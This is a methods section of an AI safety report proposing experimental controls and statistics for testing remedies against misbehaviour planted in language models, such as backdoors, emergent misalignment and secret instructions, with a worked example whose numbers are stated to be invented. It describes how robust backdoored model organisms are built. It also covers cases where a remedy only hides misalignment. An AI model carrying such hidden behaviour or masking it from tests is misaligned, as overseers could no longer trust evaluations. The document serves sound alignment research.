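The experiments above used very different controls, and many used none. This report proposes the standard below, although researchers have already recommended most of its parts. The group that tested the fifteen backdoors urges others to try training on untargeted data before they credit a more sophisticated method. Schreiber and Goldstein define emergent misalignment as the gap between a model trained on insecure code and one trained on secure code. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compares models trained on harmful medical advice with one trained on correct advice. In that study, a Qwen model refused 87% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning, 62% after training on harmful advice, and 79% after training on correct advice. About a third of the fall may be an effect of fine-tuning on any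 data, though with only 35 requests that third could also be noise.

The proposal adds a minimum set of controls, and it spells out what an experimenter may conclude from each pattern of results.

### The arms

| Arm | What the model gets | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | No further training | The measurement is noisy or has drifted |
| Unrelated text | The same amount of training on text that doesn't address the behaviour | Washout |
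| Own answers | Training on its own answers to neutral questions | The model lost the behaviour while adapting to another writer's style |
| Intervention | The proposed remedy | |
| Clean model | The remedy, given to a model that never had the behaviour | The remedy changes test scores even when there is nothing to fix |
| Random change | Random numbers added to the weights, scaled to match the remedy's change | Any disturbance of that size would have worked |

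Every experiment needs three arms: the untouched model, the unrelated text and the intervention. The specific effect can't be calculated without the rates from all three. The untouched model should answer the test questions twice, since any difference between the two readings must be noise. Kaplan did this with every model he tested, and on one set of 180 questions the two readings typically differed by about 3 points. Readings of the same unmodified Qwen also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so all three arms should run on the same server.

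The other arms are necessary only for particular claims. Training on the model's own answers is useful when another model wrote the unrelated text. A commenter on *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* suggested generating these answers with the version of the model from before anyone planted the behaviour. But those answers would be examples of the model's old conduct, so training on them might restore that conduct. It seems safer to have the model organism write the answers, on subjects where the planted behaviour rarely appears.

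To show that a method reveals something hidden, researchers must also test it on a clean model, one that never had the hidden content. After self-report training, the model organism with secret instructions confessed on 28% of the test prompts that contained no such instruction, and on 6% of ordinary Alpaca requests, up from none. Giving the same training to a Llama that never had a secret would show how much of this false confession the training produces in any model. Unlearning researchers similarly need a clean model to distinguish recovered knowledge from new learning.

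The random change belongs in experiments that edit a model directly, for example by subtracting a task vector. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* uses this kind of control for an edit that removes certain directions from a model's internal activity. Removing random directions instead scored about half as high on the study's measure of selectivity. In experiments that only train a model, the random change is too weak a control to be very useful.

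All arms should be given the same tests, and a single overall score isn't enough. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* scores eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, excludes questions about the fine-tuning topic, and also measures ability, coherence and refusals. It found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour can misbehave in very different ways. In a preliminary run of Kaplan's, two of seven traits clearly changed, but the average over all seven didn't.

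Models that can reason before answering need testing with reasoning both on and off. When Qwen was trained on medical data that was three-quarters harmful and reasoned first, its answers to questions about self-interest looked the same as those of the model trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often. Testing a remedy on that model with reasoning on could not have shown whether the remedy worked, because there was no visible misalignment to correct.

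### Matching the dose

Training on the unrelated text should match the remedy in tokens, steps, batch size, learning rate and its schedule, and type of fine-tuning. The text should also match in format and answer length, since a difference in length was enough to produce a false result when Rao and colleagues realigned a Qwen model. The simplest way to match both is to pair each of the remedy's training examples with an unrelated one that has the same layout and an answer of similar length. Training often ignores errors in predicting the user's words, and in that case only the answer tokens count toward the token total.

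Mismatched settings can strengthen a conclusion. In *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, the 70B models were trained on helpful answers at a learning rate of 0.0005 and on pirate answers at 0.0003. The helpful answers mostly failed to remove the backdoor despite the higher rate, so the rate can't explain why the pirate answers did better. If the pirate answers had been given the higher rate, it would have been unclear whether the rate or the answers made the difference.

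Two datasets can disturb a model by different amounts even when their training settings match. Suppose that after 400 steps a remedy leaves 5% of answers misaligned and lowers the model's mathematics score by 8%, while recipes leave 15% misaligned and lower the score by 2%. If recipes at three times the learning rate also leave 5% misaligned and lower the score by 8%, the remedy has only done what stronger training on recipes would do, despite its better alignment result at matched settings.

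Each arm should run at several learning rates, such as a third of the usual rate, the usual rate and three times the usual rate. The experimenter can then draw the same kind of trade-off curve that the backdoor researchers used and compare the arms at equal loss of capability. Comparisons at equal numbers of training steps are still worth reporting, because a remedy that works in fewer steps may be cheaper to run.

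The control should also get as much tuning as the remedy. If a team tries nine versions of its remedy and one of the control, the remedy has nine chances to score well by luck. Teams can avoid this by choosing settings on one set of questions and reporting results on another, which Casademunt and colleagues didn't do in their comparison with Alpaca.

#### Several unrelated datasets

One unrelated dataset isn't enough, as the gap between cooking text and school mathematics in reinthal's project showed. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 121 fine-tuned versions of one Qwen model and 92 of a Gemma model with the originals. The fine-tuning tasks weren't necessarily harmful, yet on average the models became riskier in many categories and safer in others, such as copyright. The size and direction of the change varied with the model and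 the category.

Three datasets seem reasonable: ordinary chat, raw web pages and something narrow such as school mathematics. Before the experiment, the team should name one of them as its main control, choosing the text most like the remedy in everything except the ingredient that is supposed to work. Otherwise the team could compare its remedy with whichever control did worst. *Form, Not Content?* is a precedent, as it registered its placebo controls in advance.

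#### Checkpoints and later training

Each arm should have at least four or five measurements along the way, to catch differences in speed and behaviours that return.

To test persistence, every arm then trains on another unrelated dataset, one not already used as a control. The untouched model gets this training too, the comparison missing from the persistence test by He and colleagues.

### Choosing the test model

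If unrelated text removes the behaviour at once, the experiment cannot show that a remedy does better. The backdoor research suggests planting the behaviour by full fine-tuning instead of with a prompt or a small LoRA adapter. The experimenter should then check that the behaviour survives unrelated training. A reasonable bar is set by the most robust backdoored Llamas, which kept about three-quarters of the behaviour after unrelated training had lowered their mathematics scores by 10%.

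This check should use different text from the experiment itself. If an experimenter builds ten model organisms and keeps the one that best withstands fine-tuning on cooking recipes, that choice partly reflects luck, and the recipe control will then look weaker than it is.

Some behaviours, such as emergent misalignment, may never meet this standard. For these, the best option is to compare the experimental arms at amounts of fine-tuning small enough that the control leaves most of the behaviour in place.

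#### Recipes

The way an experimenter builds a model organism can decide the result even when the behaviour is equally strong. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training recipes to build 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines when the subject is military. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every recipe, in most cases within 6 percentage points of a reference model.

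They then tried to detect the quirks with four interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. Success varied greatly between recipes, and the ranking of recipes changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. But the tools often performed poorly when the team had worked the quirk into the model's original post-training data instead of adding it afterwards. They usually did much worse still on models that had learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers.

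Szablewski and colleagues studied detection, and a recipe that hides a quirk from detection tools does not necessarily protect it from further training. But de la Fuente and Conmy found with their two versions of Qwen that the recipe also matters under further training. Under the standard, experiments should therefore use at least two model organisms, built by different recipes and matched for how often they misbehave.

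#### Naturalness

A model organism should also still work as a language model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, compared two of the cake-baking models that both showed their quirk 71% of the time. One answered ordinary chat normally, while the other got stuck repeating itself. A remedy tested on the second model might only be repairing its ability to chat.

They propose checking that the behaviour is present, that the model has kept its knowledge and its ability to chat, and that its reasoning and internal activity still resemble the original's. Of eleven earlier projects they reviewed, all reported the first and none fully reported chat quality. Their own experiments, on Llama models with planted medical biases, led them to three recommendations. They prefer direct preference optimisation to training on example answers, because it cost the models less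 of their medical knowledge. They advise against mixing in ordinary chat without a specific reason, since the models picked up its style. In one case, bullet lists appeared in 11.1% of the reasoning, up from 1.5%. And they average the finished organism with the original model:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{original} + q\,W_{organism}.$$

At $q = 0.8$, one organism showed the bias as often as at $q = 1$ and otherwise behaved more like the original model. At 0.6 or below, the bias became too rare.

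The advice on chat contradicts Minder and colleagues, who found that mixing in unrelated text removed the traces of narrow training. These medical models had hardly any of those traces to begin with, so both teams may be right about the models they studied.

For washout experiments, averaging the weights probably makes the trained behavior easier to remove, because it moves the organism a fifth of the way back to the original. Kandpal and colleagues planted backdoors under a penalty for moving away from the original weights, and those backdoors were easy to remove. None of the criteria above covers survival through further training, so an experimenter who averages the weights should repeat the robustness check afterwards.

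If naturalness and robustness conflict, the purpose of the experiment should decide which takes priority. *Your model organisms might be fried* argues that severe organisms suit tests of remedies, because a method that works near the worst case will probably work on milder ones. It argues that natural organisms suit studies of how a fault arises. Some damage is worth catching in either case. In one set of Qwen organisms trained on invented documents, 15.2% of 18,584 completions mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from those documents. Almost any later training could reduce this leakage, and a careless grader might count the reduction as a recovery.

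### How many answers and how many runs

Suppose the control leaves 15% misaligned answers and the remedy leaves 5%. The usual approximation for the number of independent answers that each arm needs is

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_C(1-p_C)+p_T(1-p_T)\big]}{(p_C-p_T)^2}.$$

Here $p_C$ and $p_T$ are the two rates, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means that the test would detect a real difference of this size in four experiments out of five. The two constants add up to 2.8, the same multiple of the standard error that Kaplan uses for the smallest change his tests can detect. The calculation gives

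$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times (0.1275 + 0.0475)}{0.01} \approx 137,$$

and a slightly stricter version of the formula gives 141, so about 140 answers per arm are enough. Smaller differences cost far more. Telling 10% from 5% takes about 430.

The answers have to be independent, and repeated answers to the same question aren't. If each question gets $m$ answers and the correlation between them is $\rho$, then $N$ answers are worth only

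$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If eight questions get fifty answers each, and answers to the same question have a modest correlation of 0.1, the 400 answers provide as much information as about 68 independent answers. Asking every arm the same questions and comparing the arms question by question recovers some of the lost precision, because a question that tends to produce bad answers does so in every arm. Kaplan also calculates his margins of error by resampling whole questions, so that six wordings of one question don't count as six independent pieces of evidence.

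*The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three answers per question. In its tests of a Llama model, a single answer agreed with the majority of twenty for 92.5% of the requests, and the majority of three agreed for 95%. Repeated answers are useful for learning how a model handles each request, but 300 questions asked once give a better estimate of an arm's average rate than 100 asked three times. A better judge would help only modestly, since the automatic grader accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in Kaplan's comparisons.

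#### Why one run per arm isn't enough

All of this concerns how precisely an experimenter has measured *one trained model*. A second run with the same data and a different random seed produces a different model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) spent weeks trying to improve a model's accuracy in Greek with better training data. They then trained the same configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point spread was larger than any data effect they had been interpreting.

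If each arm has $S$ runs with $n$ independent answers per run, and the true rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the squared standard error of the specific effect is

$$SE^2 = \frac{2\sigma^2}{S} + \frac{p_C(1-p_C)+p_T(1-p_T)}{S\,n}.$$

Grading more answers shrinks only the second term. With one run per arm and a $\sigma$ of 4 points, the first term alone gives a standard error of 5.7 points and a margin of error of 11. A difference of 10 points could therefore come from the choice of seeds alone, whether the experimenter grades 140 answers or 14,000. In Schreiber and Goldstein's test of a 70-billion-parameter Llama, for example, the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code copies was twice as large with one seed as with the other, and only the larger gap was statistically significant.

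The same reasoning applies to the number of runs as to the number of answers. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that, with their spread of 4.4 points, they would need about 11 runs per arm to confirm an effect of 6.3 points at 90% power, and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points. They didn't have the resources for either. For a 10-point effect at 80% power, their formula gives about 3 runs per arm, but a test that has to estimate the spread from so few runs needs 5.

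Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, show how to analyse so few runs. They trained a Llama on documents that present cheating on coding tests as acceptable, hoping that it wouldn't become broadly misaligned when it later learned to cheat. It became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. The error bars in their main chart are based on answers pooled across runs. In an appendix, they warn that this can understate the variation between runs, and they reduce each run to a single score. The five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36, and the four with them scored between 0.37 and 0.55.

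They then used an exact permutation test, which counts how many ways of reassigning the nine scores to the two groups would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. Only 1 of the 126 ways does, so $p$ is 0.008. The test also needs a minimum number of runs to reach significance. With three runs per arm, the smallest possible $p$ is 0.10, so even perfect separation would not be significant. The smallest possible $p$ is 0.029 with four runs per arm and 0.008 with five.

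A single run can be enough for some measurements. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, accepts one seed for measures like text generation speed, where variation within a trial bounds the error, but not for small gains from training or claims that a method is stable.

### A worked example

Suppose a team repeats the optimism experiment from the beginning of this report to this standard. All the numbers below are invented.

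The team fully fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice to misalign it. It confirms that most of the misalignment remains after a little training on poetry, and does not use the poetry data again. As before, the remedy is four epochs of training on 1,600 optimistic questions and answers about AI. The main control uses chat about gardening, matched to the AI data in number of answers, length and polite tone. The team runs each trained condition five times at each of three learning rates, and the model from each run answers 200 general questions three times.

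The first results column shows the rate of misaligned answers once training has lowered the model's score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and conversation by 3%. This threshold does not apply to the untouched model or to the random change, which is matched in size to the optimism arm's weight change instead. The last column shows the rate after every arm has trained on news articles.

| Arm | Misaligned | After news articles |
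|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 40% | 31% |
| Optimism about AI | 5% | 6% |
| Gardening chat | 15% | 14% |
| Web pages | 22% | 19% |
| School mathematics | 27% | 23% |
| Own answers | 36% | 29% |
| Random change | 39% | 31% |
| Clean model given optimism | 1% | 1% |

The total effect is 35 points, and gardening chat accounts for 25 of them. That leaves 10 points specific to the optimism data. To put an interval on this, the team looks at the individual runs:

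- Optimism: 3%, 4%, 5%, 6%, 7%
- Gardening: 10%, 13%, 15%, 17%, 20%

The variances are 2.5 and 14.5, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2.5/5 + 14.5/5} \approx 1.84$ points. A $t$-test that allows for unequal variances uses a multiplier of about 2.5, which gives an interval of roughly 5 to 15 points. The two sets of runs don't overlap, so the permutation test gives a p-value of 0.008.

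If the team had treated all 3,000 answers in each arm as independent, the interval would have been 8.5 to 11.5, about a third of the proper width. Even the wider interval applies only to these 200 questions. To generalise to others, the team would need to resample the questions as well as the runs.

By this report's verdicts, specificity partly survives, because the specific effect is clear but makes up only 29% of the total. Persistence survives, because the optimism arm kept 97% of its improvement. The news articles can't explain that, since they left the untouched model at 31%. The model's own answers hardly helped, which suggests that gardening chat works because of something its writer added, such as a different style or better manners.

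The result still doesn't show that *optimism* caused the extra effect, since any text about AI might have done the same. To find out, the team would need another arm with the same number of gloomy or neutral answers about AI, much as Tice and colleagues compared good and bad AI characters in pretraining.

Other results would have supported other conclusions:

| Result | What the team could conclude |
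|---|---|
| Gardening chat matches optimism at every dose | The experiment gives no reason to credit optimism |
| Gardening chat matches it, but web pages and mathematics stay near 40% | Polite, helpful chat is enough |
| Optimism wins at equal steps but ties at equal capability cost | The optimism data disturb the model more per step, and a stronger dose of gardening would do as well |
| The model's own answers also bring the rate to 5% | The organism is too fragile for this test |
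| The clean model goes from 1% to 8% | The remedy itself causes some misalignment |
| The optimism arm returns to 30% after the news articles | The remedy has a specific effect that doesn't last |
| The optimism arm shows 5% on ordinary questions but 30% when a question mentions a hospital | The remedy mostly hides the misalignment |

If optimism and gardening had produced similar results, the team should also say how large a difference it could have missed, which is much more useful than reporting "no significant difference". Kaplan reports the smallest range centered on zero that contains the whole 90% interval. For example, an estimate of 1 point with an interval from −3 to 5 would rule out a specific effect of more than 5 points in either direction.

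### What to report

- The rate of the behaviour in each arm, including the untouched model, with the result of every run
- For each dataset, who wrote it, its format, its average answer length and the number of tokens
- The learning rate, schedule, steps, batch size and type of fine-tuning in each arm, and how many settings the team tried
- Behaviour and capability at several checkpoints
- The number of test questions, answers per question and runs, and which of these the interval treats as independent
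- How the team built the organism, what share of its behaviour survived unrelated training beforehand, and how its other abilities compare with the original's
- Results with reasoning on and off, and with cues from the original bad data
- The rate after later training, for the untouched model too
- Which control and which comparison the team chose in advance

### What it costs

Fine-tuning at this scale takes little compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. The optimism arm trains 8 billion weights on 6,400 examples. At 300 tokens each, that comes to about $9 \times 10^{16}$ operations, or about four minutes on a GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ per second. Loading the model and other overheads might bring the total to ten minutes.

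Six arms in the table train in the first round, which takes 90 runs with three learning rates and five seeds. The second round adds 40. Together, the 130 runs take about 22 GPU-hours for one organism and 43 for two. The second round also tests persistence, so only the number of learning rates could reasonably be reduced. Grading could cost more than training, since 600 answers per run make 78,000 answers, not counting any from intermediate checkpoints. For a model with 70 billion parameters, training would cost about nine times as much.

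Few student projects could do all this, and they don't need to. A smaller version keeps the untouched model, the remedy and one well-matched unrelated dataset, with four runs per trained arm and 140 different questions. That makes eight training runs, which take less than an hour and a half, and about 1,300 answers to grade. If results don't vary much between seeds, this version can show that the remedy beats that dataset by 10 points or more, which most of the experiments in the earlier sections can't do. It can't show that the effect lasts or that the remedy would beat other unrelated text.

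When four runs are too expensive, a team can choose a measure that varies less between runs. All three Greek runs reasoned in Greek as intended, even the one whose accuracy collapsed, so the claim about language needed far fewer runs than the claim about accuracy.

Even a single control run is useful if the team does it before working on a remedy. In the experiment on secret instructions, fine-tuning on 500 Alpaca examples had an effect far larger than the seed effects above. One run would be enough to detect an effect that large and show that the team needs a sturdier model organism.
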